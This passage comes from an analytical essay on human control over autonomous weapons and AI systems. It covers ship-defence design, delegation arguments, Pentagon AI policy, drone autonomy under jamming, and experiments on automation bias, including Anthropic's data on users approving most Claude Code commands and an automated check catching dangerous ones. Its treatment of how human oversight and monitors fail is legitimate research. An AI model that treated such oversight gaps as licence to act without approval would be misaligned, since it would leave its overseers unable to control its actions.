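4. **Links to human decisions.** Whoever sets the firing conditions knows that they are answerable for them, and an investigator can trace any launch back to the people whose choices led to it.

The third property comes with the rule that people's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability. An operator in veto mode has the authority to stop a launch, but if 20 seconds is too short to recognise an airliner, the operator lacks the ability, and the navy cannot fairly hold them responsible for the result.

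Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four properties necessary but not sufficient. They also point out that people with full control of a system can use it to do wrong.

### The ship, redesigned twice

Suppose the navy asks two teams to improve the ship's approval mode. Both add a second radar. The first team wants faster launches, so its software merges the data from both radars into one track, selects a missile and fires after a 20-second countdown unless the operator objects. The second team uses automation mainly to help the operator decide.

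| Feature | First team: more automation | Second team: more control |
|---|---|---|
| Display | The word "hostile" and a countdown | Height, speed and course from each radar separately, with any civil flight that matches |
| Preview | None | Where the missile would meet the aircraft, and what else is flying nearby |
| Reversible steps | Countdown, then launch | Radio warning, then aiming the launcher, then a request for approval; the operator can cancel at each step |
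| Interlock | None | No launch if the radars disagree or the target is in an airliner corridor, unless the captain unlocks it |
| Log | Time of each launch | Everything the software displayed and the operator did |
| Training | How to start and stop the system | Practice with wrong classifications, including an airliner with a dead radio |

Most of the second team's features follow Shneiderman's general design advice, which includes continuous displays, reversible actions, clear feedback and audit trails. They also fit into the 100 seconds available. The software can send the radio warning and search the flight timetable immediately, aim the launcher after 40 seconds and prompt the operator for a decision after 60. The aircraft is then 25 kilometres away, and the operator has 40 seconds left.

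If the aircraft is an airliner whose radio has failed, the first team's operator sees "hostile" and has 20 seconds to think of a reason to doubt it. The second team's operator has had a minute to notice that the aircraft is at the height and on the course of a scheduled flight. The interlock will also block the launch if the airliner is in its corridor. If the airliner is shot down anyway, the navy can use the log to find out what misled the software or the operator, which may protect later passengers.

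The second design has drawbacks. An attacker who knows about the interlock can fly down the corridor, and the ship will lose time while the captain decides whether to release the interlock. The operator also has more to read, and a badly arranged display could leave them worse off than the single word did.

It is also unclear which ship is more automated. The second team's software performs more tasks, since it sends warnings, searches timetables and compares radars, but it leaves the launch to a person. In the four-stage model of Parasuraman and colleagues, the second ship has more automation in analysis and less in the choice of action. Shneiderman's single automation axis can't show this difference, and he criticizes the ten levels for much the same reason.

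### Are the axes independent?

The chart has examples in all four corners, which shows that automation and control are different things. A designer may still have to give up some of one to get more of the other.

Defensive weapons, Shneiderman's own example, are the hardest case for that stronger claim. He groups them with airbags as systems that must act so fast that there is "no time for human intervention or control". The second team's ship depends on having 100 seconds to respond. Against a missile that appears a few seconds from impact, the preview and the reversible steps would be useless, and the navy would have to choose between automatic fire and no defence. When time is that short, more automation means less control at the moment of firing, as on the old one-line scale.

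A machine that decides everything and ignores people leaves them no control while it runs, however good its displays are. Shneiderman's advice to raise automation and human control together can therefore apply only to automation short of that extreme.

Some would dispute that defensive weapons have low human control. Schraagen points out in *Bounded Autonomy* that people switch on the Phalanx and the Goalkeeper, set the range of target speeds and approach angles that the guns may fire at, supervise them and can physically disable them. He concludes that such autonomy is always bounded, and that the bounds make human control possible. If settings chosen beforehand count as control, these guns belong higher on the chart. But Schraagen also notes that they will destroy a friendly target that matches the settings, so even real bounds may not produce the outcome the crew wants.

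Shneiderman rates the landmine as low in automation, presumably because its mechanism is simple, whereas the ICRC counts it as an autonomous weapon. If automation means how much of a task the machine does without people, the landmine is highly automated, and so are the clock and the mousetrap. The low-control, low-automation corner would then be almost empty. Shneiderman's automation axis seems to partly measure how sophisticated a machine is, which may be one reason the two axes look so independent.

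Researchers also disagree about how people should work with these machines. Van Diggelen and colleagues want advanced systems to act as teammates, because otherwise the person supervising them has the dull job of waiting for a failure. Shneiderman insists that computers are not teammates and should remain tools. Xu (2026) tries to settle the matter in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, a recent restatement of the wider approach, by calling AI "tool + collaborator", on condition that humans keep the leading role and ultimate authority.

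Ultimate human authority is a weaker condition than it sounds, because the pilots in the 737 MAX crashes had it. Xu also observes that, unlike older automation, AI systems produce uncertain outputs and may change their behaviour as they learn. This is a serious problem for Billings's chain, in which people can monitor a machine only if they can predict it.

### What would count as measuring control

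Shneiderman concedes that his framework still needs objective measures of control and autonomy. Without them, a manufacturer can claim that its product offers high levels of both, and nobody can disprove the claim.

Van Diggelen and colleagues propose three measures of human control. The first is how much control people feel they have, which questionnaires can measure. The second is whether people had the expertise, time and awareness to decide well. The third is whether team members afterwards judge the team's decisions to have been ethically appropriate. The first is the easiest to collect and the least reliable. A pilot who had never heard of MCAS would probably have reported full control of the aircraft until the software first activated.

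*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* breaks control over weapons into parts, including awareness, control of the context, predictability and accountability. Most of these either make control possible or help to assign blame afterwards. A navy could formally meet them all and still have an operator who approves everything.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt a condition from the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, that a system is under meaningful control only if its behaviour varies with the relevant people's reasons, as the mercury in a thermometer varies with the temperature. The navy could therefore test a ship more directly by changing what the captain wants, or what the operator has reason to believe, and seeing whether the ship acts differently.

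Suppose the navy runs 100 simulated encounters and plants an error in ten of them, so that the software classifies an airliner as hostile. The software would fire at all ten if it acted alone. If operators on the first team's ship save three of the airliners and operators on the second team's ship save eight, the second design gives people more control over that error. The navy would also have to count the real attackers that each group wrongly let through, since an operator who blocked every launch would save all ten airliners but lose the ship. The test needs planted errors because, if the software were always right, a careful operator and one who approved everything by reflex would get identical scores.

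## The case for letting machines decide where they do better

If the ship's operators saved one airliner in the navy's test but let five real attackers through, the navy would have good reason to let the software fire by itself. Supporters of delegation think machines already make some military decisions better than people do.

Their simplest argument is that machines are faster. Suppose 40 small drones attack the invented ship together at 50 metres a second. Its gun has a range of 5 kilometres, so the drones reach the ship 100 seconds after coming into range. An operator who needs ten seconds to examine and approve each target can approve ten in that time, and the other 30 get through. If the gun fires without approval and needs two seconds per drone, it can engage all 40 in 80 seconds.

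The competition argument extends this to whole armed forces. If one navy requires approval for every shot and its enemy does not, the first navy will lose ships it could have saved. Sooner or later it will drop the requirement or lose the war. A government that refuses to delegate would then only give an advantage to a less scrupulous one.

The case for letting machines decide is most convincing for defence against many fast targets, though even there a ship's captain could look at the radar and approve fire on the whole group with one decision. It is much less convincing for an attack on a fixed target such as a bridge, because a person has time to decide. If two rivals both reason this way, each may give up more control than it would have if it had trusted the other to wait. This supports a treaty, if the two sides can check each other's compliance.

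### Fear, revenge and accuracy

The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known moral case for delegation in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He started from how soldiers behave, citing a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines agreed that all non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. He also listed pressures that lead soldiers to commit war crimes, including the wish for revenge after heavy losses.

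A robot has no fear of dying, so it does not have to shoot first when it is unsure. An army can send it towards a suspicious car and accept that it may lose the robot. Arkin also argued that people under stress tend to see what they expect to see. He gave the example of the US warship *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people.

Arkin proposed software called an "ethical governor". Before a robot attacks, the software checks the attack against the laws of war and the robot's orders, and allows it only if the orders call for it and no rule forbids it. Arkin expected such robots to behave better than soldiers, though not perfectly. He wanted them to work alongside soldiers on narrow tasks, and he supported a moratorium until they could behave better than soldiers.

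The governor depends on what the robot perceives, so a rule against attacking the wounded protects nobody if the sensors can't detect that a man is wounded. A machine without anger also lacks the mercy that has sometimes led soldiers to refuse orders to fire on a crowd.

Supporters of autonomous weapons also expect them to hit the wrong target less often, and some point to the accuracy of guided munitions. In *Magnifying human confusion*, published by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Heather Roff calls this reasoning a category mistake. A bomb can land exactly where someone aimed it and still destroy the wrong house. To show that autonomous weapons make fewer such mistakes, an army would have to compare how well people and software choose among the same targets.

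### When the link fails

Jamming is an argument for letting machines decide even if they judge no better than people. The pilot of a small attack drone steers by its video feed, and both the video and the pilot's commands usually travel by radio. If a jammer near the target drowns out the signal, the pilot can no longer steer.

Terminal guidance solves this by automating the last stretch of the flight. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen while the link still works. Software aboard the drone then follows that shape from one video frame to the next and steers towards it. If the link fails when the drone is 300 metres from the target and flying at 20 metres a second, the drone flies the last 15 seconds without the pilot's control.

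An analyst with Ukraine's 413th drone regiment said in 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026) that Ukraine increasingly uses drones that can finish an attack after jamming cuts the link. In June, Valle reported in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (2026) that pilots in Ukraine still flew drones to the target by hand, with neural networks steering at the end. He thought full autonomy might be technically possible but hardly desirable militarily.

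The pilot has chosen the target, so the ICRC would not count such a drone as an autonomous weapon. But the pilot can no longer override it. If an ambulance pulls up beside the vehicle in those 15 seconds, nobody can turn the drone away, just as nobody can turn away an artillery shell once it is fired.

Russia has automated other parts of the flight. Its long-range Geran drones can navigate by stored images of terrain, which makes them less dependent on satellite signals that Ukraine can jam (Murdoch, 2026, *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*). A person can still choose where the drone goes.

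It is harder to tell who chose the target of a drone that hit a Ukrainian facility in the summer of 2026. The drone, a Russian Molniya, had no control antenna. *Russia's Cheap Molniya Drone Is Learning to Strike Without Being Steered* (Litnarovych, 2026) quotes Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, as saying that it carried "only a camera and a computer". Without the antenna, a pilot probably could not have stopped it after launch. But its crew may have loaded a picture of one building, in which case it worked much like a cruise missile. If they instead told it to look for any lorry, it was an autonomous weapon.

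In August, Katola (2026) reported in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that Ukrainian investigators had found object-recognition software in the wreckage of another drone. If the headline is right, Russia has gone beyond using software to finish attacks that a pilot began. The software is good evidence of what the drone could recognise, but weaker evidence that nobody had picked the target beforehand.

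An army can sometimes overcome jamming without making its drones autonomous. Both sides also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which a radio jammer cannot affect, so the pilot keeps control to the end. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag.

### Control before launch

Supporters of delegation argue that humans keep control because people decide to build a weapon, test it and launch it on a particular mission, and remain responsible for what it does. Nathan Wood (2026), of Hamburg University of Technology, makes this argument for weapons that nobody can guide or stop after launch.

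Wood argues that people can have meaningful control over a weapon without controlling each individual attack. Requiring control of each attack would rule out missile defences that armed forces have used for decades. It would also make anti-tank mines and long-range artillery suspect, since nobody directs them at the moment they strike. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between a "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and a "firing loop", in which the weapon applies them, and he considers control over the rules sufficient.

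Wood imagines a weapon that finds tanks by radar, engine noise and ground vibration. It can distinguish a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or launch it at night, when farmers are indoors. The weapon selects which tanks to hit, but it does so because the commander wanted to destroy the tanks in that area. Wood even objects to saying that the weapon "decides" anything, because it only runs a process that people set up.

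Wood compares a commander whose weapon hits a bulldozer anyway to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building, knowing that civilians might be inside. The soldier controls the grenade but not all of its effects.

Wood calls a weapon used in this way "will-extending". He contrasts it with "will-offloading" systems, such as software that recommends targets to officers who come to trust it more than their own judgment. He thinks will-offloading systems can create greater moral and legal hazards than an autonomous weapon, even though a person makes every final decision.

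His argument is meant to show only that autonomous weapons need not be out of control, and he writes that it is not necessarily an argument in favour of them. He assumes that commanders act in good faith and understand their weapons, and he would exclude weapons that keep learning in the field.

Wood's standard is somewhat inconsistent. He says that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful control of it and is using that control criminally. But he also says that launching a weapon is not enough for meaningful control, and that the user must be able to foresee reasonably well what it will do, which someone firing blindly can't. If firing blindly counts as meaningful control, the standard protects nobody. Otherwise, the question is how much a commander must foresee, which the ICRC also asks.

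Wood's answer is also hard to reconcile with the competition argument. His commander keeps control by restricting where and when the weapon operates, and a commander worried about losing a race will want to relax those restrictions.

### The Pentagon's bet on speed

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, made the competition argument official policy in an AI strategy dated 9 January. In the memo, the department told senior leaders that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means that an AI system does what people intend, though the memo does not define the term.

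Most of the strategy is about adopting AI quickly, not firing weapons quickly. It directs officials to arrange for the latest commercial models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release. It also creates a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Read literally, that power could extend to Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, although the memo does not mention the directive.

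Two of the strategy's seven leading projects directly concern combat decisions. Swarm Forge brings elite units and technology companies together to test new ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network develops AI agents for managing battles and supporting decisions, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. The memo does not specify whether a person must approve the strike.

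A defender of the strategy can point out that delay also kills people, since a perfect system that arrives after the war protects nobody. But how much imperfection is tolerable depends on the task. The memo applies the same trade-off to a program that drafts supply requests, where an error is a nuisance, and to one that nominates targets, where an error may kill a family.

Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the department measures success by how fast it adopts AI rather than by reliability or performance. This is mostly fair, because deployment speed will be a focus of the projects' monthly reports, though the memo also requires measures of "mission impact". According to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*, a separate strategy for warships and Marine units makes the same trade-off and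 calls for AI that works on board when communications fail.

On 30 September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. He argued that the military's procedures were not keeping up with changes in warfare, according to Reuters' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth wants the command to combine buying drones with using them, so that troops and engineers can adapt the drones together. The new command is separate from a smaller one with a similar name that US Southern Command announced in April.

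The new command does not fully exist yet. Myers (2026) reports in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* that it needs legislation and that its start-up money depends on a bill that may not pass. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November sets a deadline of 7 January 2027 for proposing a commander to the president and a target of 1 October for initial operations. The mission statement she quotes is about building and sustaining cheap unmanned systems and does not mention who approves a strike, so the command's name is poor evidence that the United States has handed that decision to machines.

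### One fault in every weapon

Even if software makes fewer mistakes than people in trials, it may not do so in war. Suppose a trial includes 1,000 civilian vehicles, of which the software wrongly attacks 10 and human gunners wrongly attack 30. All ten vehicles the software attacks are buses with luggage racks, which it mistakes for rocket launchers, and the trial had only ten such buses. The army then deploys the weapon beside a road on which refugees are fleeing, where 500 of every 1,000 vehicles are buses of that kind. The software may attack all 500. The gunners would probably spare most of them, because their mistakes have many causes.

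Every weapon in the fleet runs the same software, so a second weapon would make the same mistake as the first. An enemy can exploit this by building dummies that attract the weapons or by disguising its own launchers as something the software ignores. This was easier with the drone Katola describes, because its makers left the recognition software unencrypted and Ukrainian investigators could read it.

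Supporters can reply that decoys fool people too, and that a weapon with several kinds of sensor is harder to fool than one with only a camera. They can add that an army can correct a fault shared by thousands of weapons with one software update, whereas retraining thousands of gunners would take months. The Pentagon's strategy therefore calls for "pushing updates faster than the enemy can adapt".

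Frequent updates are a good way to fix faults if somebody notices each fault early and can still reach the weapons, but jamming may prevent both. Updates can also introduce new faults, and the faster an army issues them, the less time it has to test each one.

### A Ranger's objection

Ray Ramos, a former US Army Ranger, knows how badly human judgement can fail. In August 2009 his platoon was 20 hours into a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, and his snipers and machine-gun team both reported movement. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong place. Two Rangers were hit, and one nearly lost his sight. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

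In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) nevertheless argues against letting a machine make that decision. He accepts that AI might have helped him by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions. But he argues that soldiers in close ground combat have to work out what people intend. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. "AI computes; it does not judge," he writes, and he doubts that more data or computing power will change that.

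Ramos's own story could support Arkin's side equally well, since he was exhausted, under fire and wrong. But that support is weaker than it seems, because all his sources agreed, and software with the same intercepts and reports might also have fired, and sooner. His claim that machines will never judge such scenes is a forecast, and it is the weakest part of his case.

Ramos and the supporters of delegation disagree less than his title suggests. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, where fewer things can confuse them. He objects to using them in a street full of civilians, where Arkin hoped robots would eventually behave better than frightened soldiers.

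## Do human supervisors catch the machine's errors?

In both approval mode and veto mode, the passengers on a misidentified airliner depend on an operator noticing that the software is wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic reasons for doubting that operators will in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The paper is mainly about industrial plants where a computer ran the process and a person watched for faults.

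A company installs a computer to make decisions because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check its work, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, so the operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the company bought the computer because human judgement was not good enough, that judgement is a poor test of the computer.

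Attention is another difficulty. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without paying attention to them.

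Operators also lose the skills they need in an emergency. In plants run by hand, they sometimes arrived up to half an hour before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly takes over from a computer has had no such preparation, is out of practice, and faces a process that is already going wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on operator training.

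"Impossible" is too strong for some kinds of supervision. Bainbridge's operator has to outthink the computer using the same data, but other supervisors may have information that the machine lacks. If the operator on the hypothetical ship has a flight timetable, for example, they do not have to classify radar tracks better than the software. Cancelling a launch also takes less skill than stabilising a chemical reaction.

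### Supervisors who serve as cover

Several legal and social researchers argue that a supervisor who cannot catch errors does harm. Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded in 2022 that people are mostly unable to perform the required oversight. He argued that the policies therefore make flawed systems look legitimate, because an agency with a bad algorithm can point to the official who reviews the algorithm's decisions instead of showing that it works.

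Madeleine Clare Elish was more concerned with what happens to the official. In 2019 she described operators as a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, operators in her account absorb the blame for an accident, even when they had little control over it, and this protects the technology and its makers.

The law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price complained in 2023 that lawmakers often require a human in the loop without deciding what the human is for. A person might be there to correct errors, slow the process down or take responsibility, and someone well placed for one of these jobs may be useless at another. In *The End of the Loop* (2026), DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, takes up their criticism of the "slap a human in it" approach and adds that the idea of the loop sets no standard for how good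 the person's involvement must be. He wants the Pentagon to stop using the idea and adopt meaningful human control as its standard for targeting.

Green's and Elish's arguments both depend on the premise that supervisors usually miss the machine's errors. If an official catches most of an algorithm's errors, the review is a real safeguard, and it is fair to hold the official responsible for the rest.

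### Three deaths in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March one battery hit a British Tornado, killing its crew of two, and on 2 April another hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures. An automated aid made the first error, and the army's practice of defaulting to automatic settings made that error less likely to be corrected. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats and had not prepared them to identify false alarms.

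That crew could have held fire but had little reason to. The track matched the profile of a missile, and the aircraft did not respond to the identification query. To save the Tornado, they would have had to distrust both indications, and nobody had taught them when to do that.

Supervisors can also be wrong to distrust the machine. In 1988, the crew of the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

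Psychologists call the first kind of mistake automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or miss what it does not flag, despite other available evidence. The second is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. The shootings show that both mistakes can kill, but they do not show how often either happens, because nobody counts the false alarms that crews correctly ignore.

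### Automation bias in the laboratory

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment with students in a simple flight simulation. All the students had gauges that were always right, and some also had an automated aid that was usually right. The students with the aid did worse. They missed events that the aid failed to announce (errors of omission) and followed its instructions when the gauges contradicted them (errors of commission).

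The screen showed these students everything they needed to catch the aid's mistakes. However, students in a simulation have little at stake, and trained crews might behave differently.

In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments on the effects of different amounts of automation. More automation generally improved performance and reduced people's workload as long as the machine worked. When it failed, people who had been using more automation coped worse and understood the situation less well. This harm was most likely when the automation went beyond analysing information to selecting the action.

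An operator whose software displays an aircraft's height and course will probably catch more mistakes than one whose software recommends a missile. The two designs automate different stages of the four described earlier, though they may do the same amount of computing.

A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite in their 2026 paper, found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A more reliable machine makes fewer errors, but people are more likely to miss each one.

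### Experiments with soldiers

Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* ranks unmitigated automation bias as the chief danger in military teams of people and machines. Until recently, hardly anyone had tested this on military staff.

Horowitz and Kahn first tested 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw a partly hidden aircraft for seven or ten seconds and had to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. Most then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

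People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 per cent likelihood of changing their answer after AI advice. The likelihood rose to 25 per cent among people with somewhat more, then fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI overestimate both the technology and their own understanding of it.

The differences are small, and the curve measures how much people relied on the advice, not how many errors they caught. Someone who switched to a right answer counts the same as someone who switched to a wrong one. The sample also included very few real experts, since only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

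Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample, and looked separately at the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's answer against a guide. After adjusting for age, sex, attitudes to AI, knowledge of AI and skill at the task, they estimated that cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent for members of the public.

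The cadets also changed their answers more often when the advice came from a source described as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of rounds) than from one described as still in testing (4.6 per cent). Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the academy's training explains the result, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Other explanations are possible, because the cadets volunteered in return for a small course bonus and took the test three years after the public did. Once the researchers had separated cadets from the public, knowledge of AI did not predict who followed bad advice, which counts against the idea that teaching people about AI protects them. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that training could reduce automation bias, but that the cadets' training was probably not representative of the military as a whole.

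The same paper reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure is hard to use because it seems to include people who kept a first answer that was already right.

A larger experiment, reported in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), points the other way. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky tested a replica of an AI system that recommends targets. The participants were 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). They were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. This difference disappeared when the information was more detailed.

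In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) complains that legal scholars often assume automation bias in targeting without evidence. He and his co-authors found no evidence of it, though he warns against relying on a single study.

His complaint is justified, but officers who are reluctant to approve an AI's recommendations are not necessarily good at spotting the bad ones. An officer who distrusts every recommendation equally will reject good ones along with bad ones. The extra detail made officers as willing to approve the AI's targets as a human's, which is an improvement only if most of the additional approvals were correct.

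Neither the American nor the Israeli experiment reproduced a long shift in which the machine had already been right hundreds of times. Bainbridge would have expected the worst lapses during such a shift.

### Counting both kinds of mistake

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. A supervisor reviews them all and rejects 5 per cent of the 900 correct ones (45). The table compares the results with no supervisor, with one who catches 30 per cent of the errors, and with one who catches 80 per cent.

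| | No supervisor | Catches 30% | Catches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations accepted | 1,000 | 925 | 875 |
| Wrong ones among them | 100 | 70 | 20 |
| Share of accepted that are wrong | 10% | 7.6% | 2.3% |
| Right ones rejected | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| All mistakes | 100 | 115 | 65 |

The supervisor who catches 30 per cent of the errors lets fewer wrong recommendations go ahead, but also rejects some correct ones, so the total number of mistakes rises from 100 to 115. At this rate of false rejections, a supervisor has to catch more than 45 per cent of the errors to reduce the total.

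Whether the weaker supervisor is worth having depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If approving a wrong recommendation means bombing a family, and wrongly rejecting a correct one means an analyst looks at the target again tomorrow, 30 fewer wrong strikes are easily worth 45 delays. The same trade may not be worthwhile on a ship under missile attack, where a wrong rejection could sink the ship.

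Human supervision becomes harder to justify as machines become more accurate. If only 10 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, a supervisor who still rejected 5 per cent of the right ones would wrongly reject about 50. Even if the supervisor caught all 10 errors, these rejections would amount to about five times as many mistakes as the machine would make alone.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled more than 100 experimental studies and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The gap was 0.23 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread). Working together improved the results when people were better than the AI, but made them worse when the AI was better.

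Most of those studies used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, such as language models, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people without it. In the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

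These averages support the case for delegation, but less strongly than they seem to. Few of the experiments resemble supervising a weapon, and we can learn little from an average score about the rare, disastrous errors that supervisors are there to prevent. An experimenter can also see afterwards whether the person or the AI did better, but an army has to choose between them before the battle, and conditions may differ from those in which it tested the software.

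### When people approve almost everything

The best recent evidence on long stretches of supervision comes from programming. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, it used to ask permission before each action. Users approved 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

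That figure alone is weak evidence, because most commands are harmless. The company therefore paid 1,053 testers to work in a test environment and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands, or 13.6 per cent. The rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

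An automated check that reviews each command and blocks the risky ones stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. These included 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked only six that the check had missed. If either could have stopped a command, they would have caught 943 together, so adding a person to the automated check would have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point.

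Anthropic's results should be read with caution because the company was defending its decision to replace most approvals with the automated check. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a file had been deleted. Anthropic also does not report how many safe commands the check blocked in the experiment, so readers cannot compare the check's total errors with the testers'. But the decline during a session is hard to dismiss, since the later testers had no less at stake than the earlier ones.

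The same users were much less willing to approve larger decisions. They rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presented for a whole piece of work. In many of those cases they probably disagreed about how to do the work rather than spotting a dangerous error, but the rejections show that people who approve commands by reflex will still think about a plan.

About 62 per cent of users had also, at some point, either switched off permission requests altogether or set the program to run a type of command without approval. If an organisation requires approval for every action, its staff may turn off the requests without telling it.

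As users gain experience, they seem to move from being in the loop, where they approve individual actions, to being on the loop, where they monitor the program and interrupt it when needed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the program run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Yet the experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners.

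Anthropic interprets the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible, but they are weaker evidence that users catch dangerous actions. Users most often interrupted to supply technical context or corrections (32 per cent of cases). The next most common reason was that the program was slow, stuck or doing too much.

### What has improved detection

Skitka and her colleagues tested several remedies for automation bias in 2000. Telling people they would have to account for their overall performance, or the accuracy of their decisions, reduced the bias. Training about the bias reduced errors of commission, but people still missed events that the aid failed to announce. Putting two people on the task instead of one made no difference to either kind of error.

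The result on accountability complicates Elish's argument. Blaming an operator after an accident protects nobody, but an operator who knows beforehand that they will have to explain their decisions may check more carefully, provided they have the means to check. The result for pairs gives armed forces reason to doubt that adding a second signature to an approval form makes errors less likely.

A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited in the West Point study, found that the most effective designs make people think critically about the machine's output and verify it themselves. That favours displays with separate sources of evidence, like those on the second team's ship.

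The evidence on explanations is mixed. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people's gains over working alone were larger when the AI's recommendations came with explanations. But the review by Romeo and Conti found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding to follow can increase misplaced trust. An explanation can make both right and wrong recommendations more persuasive. To find out whether explanations help, an army would have to count the wrong recommendations that officers approve with and without them.

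Dividing the work looks more promising than having a person review everything. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, even compared with the better of the two working alone, but the finding was exploratory and cannot establish cause. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) tested a version of the idea in an online fact-checking experiment. People put in less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy was to let the AI decide those cases alone and send the uncertain ones to people, along with the AI's prediction.

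Sending only uncertain cases to people puts human attention where it is most useful, but it depends on the machine assigning low confidence to its errors. If the software mistook every bus with a luggage rack for a rocket launcher with high confidence, it would never send one to a person. In security work, people would therefore still need to inspect a random sample of the high-confidence cases.

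There is less direct evidence that practice with the machine's failures helps operators, though the Patriot inquiry suggests they need it. Bainbridge recommended that operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or train on simulators if that was impractical. She thought it would be a mistake to keep operators alert by making the computer fail more often, because they would stop trusting it. A navy could avoid this loss of trust by planting errors only in simulated encounters, as in the test of the two ships, but operators who know they are in a simulator may be more suspicious than they would be at sea.

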